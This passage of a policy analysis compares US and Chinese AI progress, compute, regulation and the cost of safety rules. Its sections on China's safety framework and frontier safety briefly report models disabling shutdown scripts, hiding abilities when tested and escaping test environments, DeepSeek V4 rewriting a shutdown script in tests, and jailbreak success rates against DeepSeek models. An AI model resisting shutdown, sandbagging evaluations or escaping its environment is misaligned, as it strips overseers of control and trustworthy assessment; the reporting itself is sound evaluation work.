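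Both organisations measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is today. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) also looks forwards, at how long the follower will need to reach where the leader is today. This forward-looking gap is the one that matters for whether a lead lasts, but it is a forecast. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, scaling01 calculated a backward-looking gap of about five months on Epoch's index. The forward-looking gap was longer. If their recent trends continue, Moonshot and its rival Z.ai would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after its release. On the trend for Chinese models as a whole, the match would come in March 2027, 11 months after the release.

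| Measured by | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| The same model on tests DeepSeek chose | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | about 6 |
| scaling01, July 2026, Epoch's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026, Artificial Analysis's old index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| EconoTimes, December 2026, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 |

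Most of the spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing any results. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, and scaling01 noticed that 24 of them were on vision or agents, with none on hacking and little serious mathematics.

The lead also differs by field. Kimi K3 beat the best American models at designing web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it upset officials who had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month lead. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, found that it performed significantly below the strongest recent models on hacking tasks. On a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) podcast, Chris McGuire put that deficit at about six months. Z.ai's model did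 relatively better at hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put it about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

Most of the stricter estimates put the lead at four to eight months in mid-2026. Sacks's figure is at the upper end of that range or just above it. Only the old Artificial Analysis index gives a lead of weeks. The lead has narrowed on some stricter measures too. According to The Decoder, the British institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

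All these comparisons cover only disclosed models, so they probably understate the lead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American companies could hide about a month of their lead.

A lead that stays the same in months can still grow in capability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. It also estimated that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a pace at which 8 points would take seven months. Most likely, the frontier has been moving faster than its long-run trend. GPT-6 Astra stood at 166 by the autumn, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Kimi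 K3's provisional score in July was about 155.5.

### Compute

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in test scores. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, puts it at about nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) gave the United States 77 per cent of total capacity and China 12 per cent, a little over six to one. The two estimates may have been made differently, but they show no sign of the convergence seen in test scores.

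Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites an estimate of roughly 11 to one if Washington tightened its export controls. It also cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, or ratios of 25 to one and 50 to one. These wider ratios are compatible with Parrack's figures because they compare only what two companies produce in a year. Chinese developers also use American chips that they bought earlier, smuggled in or rent in other countries, and American companies also use chips designed by Google and Amazon.

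*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, rejects comparisons of national totals. It argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans, and that it has enough to equal the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. The paper predicts that this will get harder, because a frontier model in 2030 may need millions. Parrack finds a smaller gap between individual companies than between the two countries, and estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart.

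According to RAND, the rest of the national advantage can still be used to run AI for more customers, try more research ideas and support several leading companies at once. Parrack notes that even if both countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

### Adoption

Adoption is the hardest of the four to measure. In the 30 days to 7 October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on OpenRouter. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion, and two models from the phone maker Xiaomi were in the top ten. But OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for cheap models, and most customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't use it. Anthropic, which competes with these models, says that large companies still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones.

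Nobody publishes comparable figures for military use. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but these purchases do not show which country is ahead. The evidence on industry is slightly better. The Stanford index for 2026 puts the United States ahead on notable models (50 to 30) and private investment, and China ahead on research publications and industrial robots. Factories with many robots give China more places to try AI, and its government has made adoption a priority, but the number of robots does not show how well those factories use AI.

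### How a lead leaks away

Astral Codex Ten estimates that having ten times the compute should give a lead of one to two years. The measured lead is usually well under a year. Part of the difference may arise because individual laboratories are more evenly matched than countries, as CSIS argues. Much of the rest is probably due to Chinese developers learning from American ones, which they can do at every stage of a model's life.

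While a company is still training a model, only its staff and anyone who has broken into its computers know how it works. Abiri mentions a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its technology. Theft of a finished model's parameters would be the most abrupt leak, since it would erase the time lead on that model in a day, although the thief would still need chips to run it. Parrack says that frontier companies are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state, and that the American lead is "functionally illusory" as long as China could take much of it overnight.

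Knowledge spreads more slowly through staff who change jobs. Contracts can stop an engineer from taking documents to a new employer, but not from remembering which approaches failed. Abiri cites one survey in which a third of early-career workers with AI skills had changed jobs within a year, and another that found 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. The second figure is ambiguous, because many of those researchers work in the United States and add to the American lead unless they go home.

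Once a model is on sale, rivals can distil it by training their own model on its answers. Anthropic alleges that Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. Rivals can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. Either way, they get some of the benefit of the American company's research without having to discover the methods themselves. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this.

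How much distillation contributes is disputed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, but Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own architecture. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, concedes that Chinese developers went quiet for two months after American companies strengthened their defences, but says that K3.1 Pro then disproved the theory that they depend on copying. This is a fair reply to the claim that distillation explains everything, but a weaker one to the claim that it helps a lot, since Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences went up.

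Publication spreads knowledge further, because other laboratories can try a technique as soon as a paper describes it and can build directly on open-weight models. Abiri cites Stanford figures showing that developers released about two-thirds of new foundation models openly in 2023, up from 44 per cent the year before. Knowledge now spreads in both directions, since Americans can download Chinese models too. This sharing may be declining, however, as Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

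Falling costs would erode a lead even if nothing else did. Abiri reports that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, and that the price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. DeepSeek said it spent only about $6 million on the training behind its January 2025 model, against roughly $100 million for the American equivalent, though its total development costs were probably far higher. Cheaper training makes it easier to match last year's best models, but it also lets the leader do more with the same budget. Any particular advantage is therefore shorter-lived, but the gap doesn't necessarily close.

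In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish Chinese capabilities that come from domestic chips, talent and data from those derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. Measurements of the gap cannot separate the two. Cutting off the American sources could quickly widen the lead if most Chinese progress depends on them, but would change little if most of it is homegrown.

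### How a lead could compound

The argument that a lead will last starts with compute. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to make training efficient, and these let it get more from its chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) described this as a self-reinforcing cycle and expected the gap between the United States and China to widen.

Once AI can do research itself, it adds another feedback loop. Chips then also supply research labour, and the country with the better model has better researchers to build the next one. Because research does not divide neatly into parallel tasks, Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives only about 1.9 times the research speed. On this estimate, speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a laboratory would need about four times the compute to work twice as fast. At 1.9 times the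 Chinese speed, American developers who started six months ahead would extend their lead to about 17 months after one year, if nothing leaked.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the crucial period of AI-driven acceleration to come in 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chipmakers are still trying to catch up. If it came in the late 2030s instead, China might already have closed the compute gap.

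So far the time lead has not compounded in this way. The United States already had far more compute than China in 2025, yet its time lead stayed about the same or shrank. People who believe in compounding can reply that leaks cancelled the advantage, and that AI has only recently become good enough to speed up research much. Sceptics argue that catching up is easier than leading because the follower knows what is possible and roughly how to get there.

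Whether the American lead is shrinking or growing depends on the index used. On the old Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, and projected that they would overtake them in late 2027. On Epoch's index, scaling01 found that Anthropic was gaining 18 points a year even without Mythos Preview, against 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot, and the Chinese trend never caught up. The second result deserves more weight because Epoch's method accounts for how hard each test is, but scaling01 based it partly on provisional scores.

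### Months or years

Abiri concludes that advantages in AI last "months, not decades". Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It predicts that the lead would grow if governments cut off China's access to smuggled chips and foreign data centres and stopped distillation. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Abiri describes a period when most of these routes were open to China. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, which copies its products.

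The most useful evidence would be how long after an American model's release a Chinese model first matches it on private tests, counting only American models released after the leaks had narrowed. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are early candidates. A Chinese match by the summer of 2027 would count against Anthropic's prediction, but only if distillation and foreign computing really have been cut back. If no Chinese model matches them before the end of 2027, Abiri's generalisation no longer holds. The comparison assumes that American developers keep up their own pace.

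Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates at 161 on Epoch's index, will provide an earlier test. If a Chinese model first reaches that level around the new year, the lead will have lasted eight or nine months. Most of the leaks were open for much of that period, so the result would test Abiri's claim more than Anthropic's.

New American limits on overseas data centres and stronger defences against distillation are already delaying Chinese flagship models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lead over China could grow to nine months. Moonshot usually takes about six months between major releases and expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its foreign computing, according to The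 Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

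## How China regulates AI and what it is competing for

American chip controls hold Chinese developers back, but Eric Schmidt has claimed that Chinese regulation does not. The argument for loosening Western rules depends on that claim being at least roughly true. It also depends on China having the same goal as the United States. If China is mainly trying to put AI into factories and hospitals, it gains less from a Western pause in building ever more capable models than people making the argument assume.

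On paper, China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. A Chinese company generally cannot offer a chatbot to the public until the government has accepted its registration, and no American law requires this. But the Chinese government mostly checks what the chatbot writes about politics, and pays much less attention to whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### What a company must do before release

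China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship. Its first AI rules, in force since March 2022, cover the algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds, shops and video apps. Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion must register them within ten working days of launch. The rules also let users switch off personalised recommendations, combining political control with consumer protection.

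In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. They would have required a government security assessment of every service and made companies responsible for the truth of their models' output. Abiri reports that the final Interim Measures, which took effect that August, dropped both requirements. Services that could influence public opinion still need a security assessment and a registered algorithm, and all services must uphold "core socialist values".

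The CAC also exempted research and any model that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. This matters a great deal for frontier safety because, under the Interim Measures, a Chinese company can train a model of any size and use it internally without telling the regulator. California's SB 53, by contrast, applies to developers based on how much compute they used in training, regardless of who their customers are.

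For the assessment, a national standard requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a list of permitted ones, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything. The list of risks starts with subversion of state power and also includes discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. It does not include biological weapons or a model escaping human control. According to HRIC (2026), a human rights group, a July 2026 study found that political requirements had become more deeply embedded in such standards.

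Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that these pre-release checks could also hold back a dangerous model. The government could add questions about hacking or pathogens to a test that companies already have to pass, which would be easier than creating a licensing system from scratch. But the test only covers public services in China. If a company posts a model's parameters online, people elsewhere can use the model anyway.

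Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. The newer rules mostly protect consumers. In 2026 the CAC finished its rules on AI companions and banned virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the regulator dropped draft requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that advises on AI safety and tests models.)

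| Rule | Duty before release | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, 2022 | Usually none; register soon after launch | Political control, consumer protection |
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Security assessment and registration for most public chatbots | Political control |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Build in visible and hidden labels | Consumer protection, control of false information |
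| AI companion rules, 2026 | Keep virtual partners and relatives away from minors | Consumer protection |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | None; voluntary guidance | All of these, and catastrophic risk |

China has no general AI law, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that experts had drafted some. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, contains a clause on AI that is mostly a statement of policy. The courts have been more specific. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion in which the Supreme People's Court said that the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it is at fault. The court was stricter about robots and other AI with a physical body.

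### The national safety framework

China addresses catastrophic AI risk mainly in non-binding documents. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written under the CAC's guidance by TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that even the first version covered frontier risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the second version added five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

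*《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, announced the third version of China's AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The TC260 committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls innovation the "first priority", but it also discusses dangers that Western safety researchers would recognise. It warns that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and raises the question of whether AI will advance beyond what humans can foresee and control. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. It also says that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy.

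The committee also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for censorship, hacking, supply chains and human extinction. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Western negotiators should therefore ask Chinese officials who support "AI safety" which risks they mean.

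The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called the second version a useful sign of what Chinese policy experts were thinking and a possible preview of technical standards and regulation. Some of this is happening. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that China's main AI standards body had set up a safety working group and that a state-backed testing institution had added frontier risks to its benchmark. CAICT, a government think tank, invites companies to register for safety evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described another state-led test in July, where the concerns included data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

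### Is enforcement lenient?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that China is deliberately lenient. According to Abiri, she thinks light regulation may give Chinese AI companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. If so, the Chinese government is making a similar calculation to the White House. The Chinese government softened both the 2023 rules and the companion rules between draft and final text, in ways that benefited industry. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not hurry to make further binding law and used the yearly framework to maintain its influence.

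Enforcement has tightened since Zhang made her argument. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this to the labelling duties and new rules for particular sectors. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Both belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, so enforcement extends to large firms.

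Zhang's description still fits the rules that matter most to the race. The government is strict about political content and increasingly strict about labeling and protecting children, but it has put few binding limits on how capable a model may become. Schmidt is wrong if he means that Chinese companies are unregulated, but closer to the truth if he means that regulation does not stop them from building stronger models.

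### The record on frontier safety

China imposes few binding duties on AI developers to address catastrophic risk, so most of what they do about it is voluntary. According to Anthropic, in 2025 only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and could match published safety results to only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those 31 had results available by launch. The 857 releases probably include many small models and minor updates, for which a full safety report would be excessive. Companies may also test without publishing, and the registration rules require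 many of them to test. But those tests are mainly about content, and outsiders cannot check results that only the company and the regulator see.

The best-known test of a Chinese model's safeguards comes from CAISI, the American government's testing centre. In 2025 it gave DeepSeek's R1-0528 overtly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt so that a model ignores its safety training. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

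That is a very large difference, but it measures only how easily a user can talk a model out of refusing. A model may comply and still give useless instructions. American companies had also probably trained their models against well-known jailbreaks, so a new jailbreak might have worked on them more often. R1-0528 is also an open-weight model, so a determined user could have removed its refusals by retraining it. Better refusals would mainly have stopped casual misuse and misuse through DeepSeek's own service.

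By late 2026 DeepSeek had paid Concordia AI to test a newer model, with no say over the tests or the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, and compares the model with its predecessor, two Chinese rivals and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model was substantially safer than its predecessor. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas, and it could not carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target by itself.

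The safeguards were still weak against a persistent attacker. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. These scores are not comparable with CAISI's 94 per cent because the attacks and scoring were different. Guardrails, extra protections added around a model, recovered 18 to 47 points. DeepSeek can apply them on its own servers, but someone who downloads the model can leave them out.

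The testers also checked whether the model would let itself be switched off. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often recognised that it was being tested. It might behave better or worse in real use.

Other Chinese developers have also become more careful with their strongest models. Concordia AI reported in the autumn that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's offensive hacking abilities and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. In December, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax held back some abilities of its new model, M4, after finding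 that it could break modern encryption schemes with no publicly known weakness and attack MiniMax's own systems. It will offer the withheld abilities only to selected Chinese research institutions. Ma's newspaper, the *Global Times*, belongs to the Communist Party and has reason to flatter Chinese companies, but developers do not usually publicize that their models can attack their own systems.

These measures look a lot like the voluntary ones that American developers adopted earlier, and they came as Chinese models became dangerous enough to need them. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's largest AI conference, found that most frontier developers treated safety as a compliance requirement rather than a research priority of their own.

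### What China wants from AI

In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. OpenAI has warned that China wants to overtake the United States by 2030, probably taking the date from this goal. Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he told officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". China clearly wants to lead in AI, but it could lead in research, industry or military power without trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

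The government's largest AI programme promotes the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched "AI+", a plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but no date for building human-level AI. *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the focus in generative AI is also moving from development towards application and regulation.

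China also wants other countries to use its models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that China deliberately releases open-weight models to make the world dependent on them, with support from state policy and capital. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release them, since free models win customers from better-known American rivals. In either case, the prize is the one Sacks described for the United States, but with the world running on Chinese technology instead.

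Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate aim. Chief executives raising money for data centres have reason to talk this way, in China as in America, and their goals may not be the government's. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank gave the risk of losing control of AGI a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. A government that took this view would have little reason to rush to build AGI.

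### Is China racing to superintelligence?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear to be racing, because it neither talks nor acts, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. The paper also sees less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. It quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", but warns that China could start racing if it comes to believe the story.

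The point about secrecy was stronger when Chinese companies gave away their best models. By the end of October 2026 China had its own export controls on AI, and MiniMax is keeping some of M4's abilities in China, although Concordia AI did not expect the controls to end open-weight releases. Public statements are also limited evidence, because a government that started a crash programme would probably hide it. Rendall and his co-authors mention that the United States has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. This suggests that Washington has not always acted as if it were in a race, but it is weak evidence about Beijing.

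Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. It cites tens of billions of dollars in state investment in AI and chips, and army strategists who hope AI will help China match and then surpass the American military. It also describes the use of AI for censorship and hacking, and for mass surveillance in Xinjiang, where the police have used facial recognition and biometric data against ethnic minorities. It considers AI+ part of the same contest, because a country that applied slightly weaker models faster could gain an advantage over one with better models.

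This is good evidence that China wants AI for national power, and it gives other countries reason to worry about Chinese leadership in AI. It is weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence, since a government could do everything on the list without believing that superintelligence is possible. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good, and it expects a continuing contest for advantage. The two accounts are therefore partly compatible, because China can compete hard for military and economic advantage without going all out to build superintelligence first.

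They differ most on what China would do if it had more chips. Anthropic says that Chinese executives name the shortage of compute as a chief obstacle, so the lack of a race might show only that China lacks the chips for one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the focus on other kinds of progress both to such constraints and to government policy. How Beijing uses the chips it already has can help separate these causes. If CSIS is right, China could match the largest American training runs of 2025 by putting enough chips in one place. Beijing has not announced any such project, and AI+ spreads computing across the economy. This supports Rendall and his co-authors only modestly, because the government could change course quickly and might not announce it.

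If China is competing mainly through adoption, cutting safety rules for the few companies that build frontier models is a poor way to respond. Electricity, prices and rules on how AI is used would affect the outcome more. Whether China would join a slowdown is less clear. A government that isn't counting on superintelligence gives up less by agreeing to limits on it, but may also see less need for them. TC260's warnings about self-improving AI suggest that some Chinese officials now see a need, although the committee still calls innovation the first priority.

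## How much rules slow AI development

American advocates of looser rules want faster AI development, so the strength of their case depends on how much the rules slow it. A rule can slow AI by diverting money and staff, delaying the release of a finished model, delaying training, or discouraging other organisations from using AI.

Duties like those in California's SB 53 mostly cost developers money, because developers do not have to wait for permission. Mandatory pre-release testing, which the United States does not have, would delay a finished model for as long as the test took. The EU's duties for high-risk systems cost their makers money and can delay a product's launch, and some customers may decide that the product is no longer worth the trouble. Colorado-type duties fall largely on employers, schools and hospitals, and their main drawback is that they discourage those organisations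 from trying some AI tools.

| | Money and staff | Delay before release | Delay to training | Less use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53-type duties** | Main cost | Little | None | None |
| **Mandatory pre-release testing** | Some | Main cost | None | Little |
| **EU high-risk duties** | High for each product | Some | None | Some |
| **Colorado-type duties** | Some | Little | None | Main cost |

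None of these rules delays a training run. To delay one, a government would need a stronger measure, such as requiring a licence for training runs above a certain size or ordering a pause.

### What safety duties cost in days

In 2025 the blog Astral Codex Ten roughly estimated what AI safety rules would cost companies. It put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. It allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work, because salaries there would be higher. It guessed that GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would cost at most a thousandth as much as training. People who worked at AI companies said that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. Outside audits and location checks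 on chips, the rules that safety campaigners wanted next, might add another 1 per cent.

An American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then afford one about 9.8 times as large, because 10 divided by 1.02 is 9.8. If every tenfold step in compute is worth the one to two years that the blog assumes, a rule that raises training costs by a fraction *c* takes this much off the lead:

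time lost = log₁₀(1 + *c*) × 12 to 24 months

| Added to training cost | Time lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 15 to 30 days |
| 100% | 3.6 to 7.2 months |

The United States loses the same number of days whether it starts with nine times China's compute or only twice as much, though a few days matter more when the lead is small. Sacks thinks America leads by six to nine months. If ten times the compute is worth only that much time, a 2 per cent cost sets America back about two days.

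The blog considers the possibility that its estimate is ten times too low and that legislators will pass ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10 per cent would double the cost of training, which could erase the whole American lead. The argument that safety rules do little to slow development therefore applies to the rules legislators have proposed so far, and would need to be reassessed for a much longer list. For comparison, the blog cites a projection that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in newly added compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same formula, a drop from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months.

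### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula treats a rule as an added cost, but a company cannot always make up lost time by spending more. If a government halted training for 90 days, the developer would lose a third to a half of a six-to-nine-month lead. A rule that only raised costs would have to make training 33 to 78 per cent more expensive to set the developer back as much.

A 90-day hold on release is much less harmful, because the company can keep training its next model. It loses sales and users' reports of problems, and some customers may choose a Chinese model while they wait, but Chinese developers also have to wait to distil the new model. The hold would do more harm if it also barred the company's own researchers from using the model.

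Chinese companies have already faced delays of this kind. Abiri reports that Baidu, the search company, held back its chatbot Ernie Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Eleven companies had approval within a month of the 2023 rules taking effect, and by March 2025 the government had registered 346 services. Abiri says that most leading models were later approved within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. The first companies to face a new review may therefore be delayed far longer than later ones, and in a close race the first are likely to be the leaders.

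He also argues that predictable procedures make regulation fast. After the American drug regulator was given fixed deadlines and began collecting fees from the industry, its median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A 9.9-month review of AI models, however, would last longer than most estimates of the American lead. By his figures, Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent by letting firms test new products in a supervised "sandbox". But that reduction is relative to the regulator's ordinary process, and an AI developer in the United States usually needs no authorisation at all.

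### What Europe's privacy law did to start-ups

AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects well. Economists have had longer to study the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and people who want lighter AI rules find their best evidence in that research. Since May 2018 the GDPR has required firms to have a legal basis for using personal data, to let people see and delete their data, and to report breaches. Firms that break the rules can be fined up to 4 per cent of global revenue.

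Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture capital deals from January 2014 to April 2019, comparing the change in the number of EU deals after the GDPR took effect with the change in the United States. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 per cent relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was about 31 per cent for companies that rely more on data and 30.3 per cent for those up to three years old. The larger drop among data-heavy companies makes it more likely that the law was responsible, because they had the most to lose from a privacy law.

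A newer study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), also compares industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use little, which removes the effect of any shock that hit all European start-ups equally. Financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 per cent in the European industries that use a lot of data. Some investors changed what they funded instead of leaving. IAPP's *Academic report* notes that investment in European start-ups working on privacy and security rose by 50 per cent.

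The most dramatic claim is that the GDPR drove about a third of available apps out of Google's Play Store and halved the number of new ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reached this conclusion by tracking 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019. Its economic model implied that, in the long run, users would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

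The apps that left were mostly unimportant, with a combined market share of about 3.3 per cent. The fall in new apps matters more, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary of the study, reports that 40 per cent fewer new apps became very popular.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had mistaken a clean-up by Google for an effect of the GDPR. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. The Play Store lost over 116,000 apps in one day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable fall, though the law applied there too.

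This objection is strong against the figure for apps that disappeared but weaker against the finding on new apps, though Google also changed how it reviewed and recommended apps around that time. The clean-up cannot explain the results of a survey of 650 German developers, in which one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The law probably reduced the supply of new apps, but by less than half.

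The effect on ordinary firms looks smaller. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data and used 15 per cent less computation, relative to the American firms. The researchers estimated that the law had made data 22 per cent more expensive. But most firms spend little on data, so total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, with software firms at the top of that range. Across the industries studied, the increase still came to €18.1 billion a year.

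Those estimates leave out any harm to innovation and any benefit from better privacy. The 15 per cent fall in computation may be the best available evidence that a use rule can slow adoption, because a firm that stores less data and runs fewer computations probably also does less with AI.

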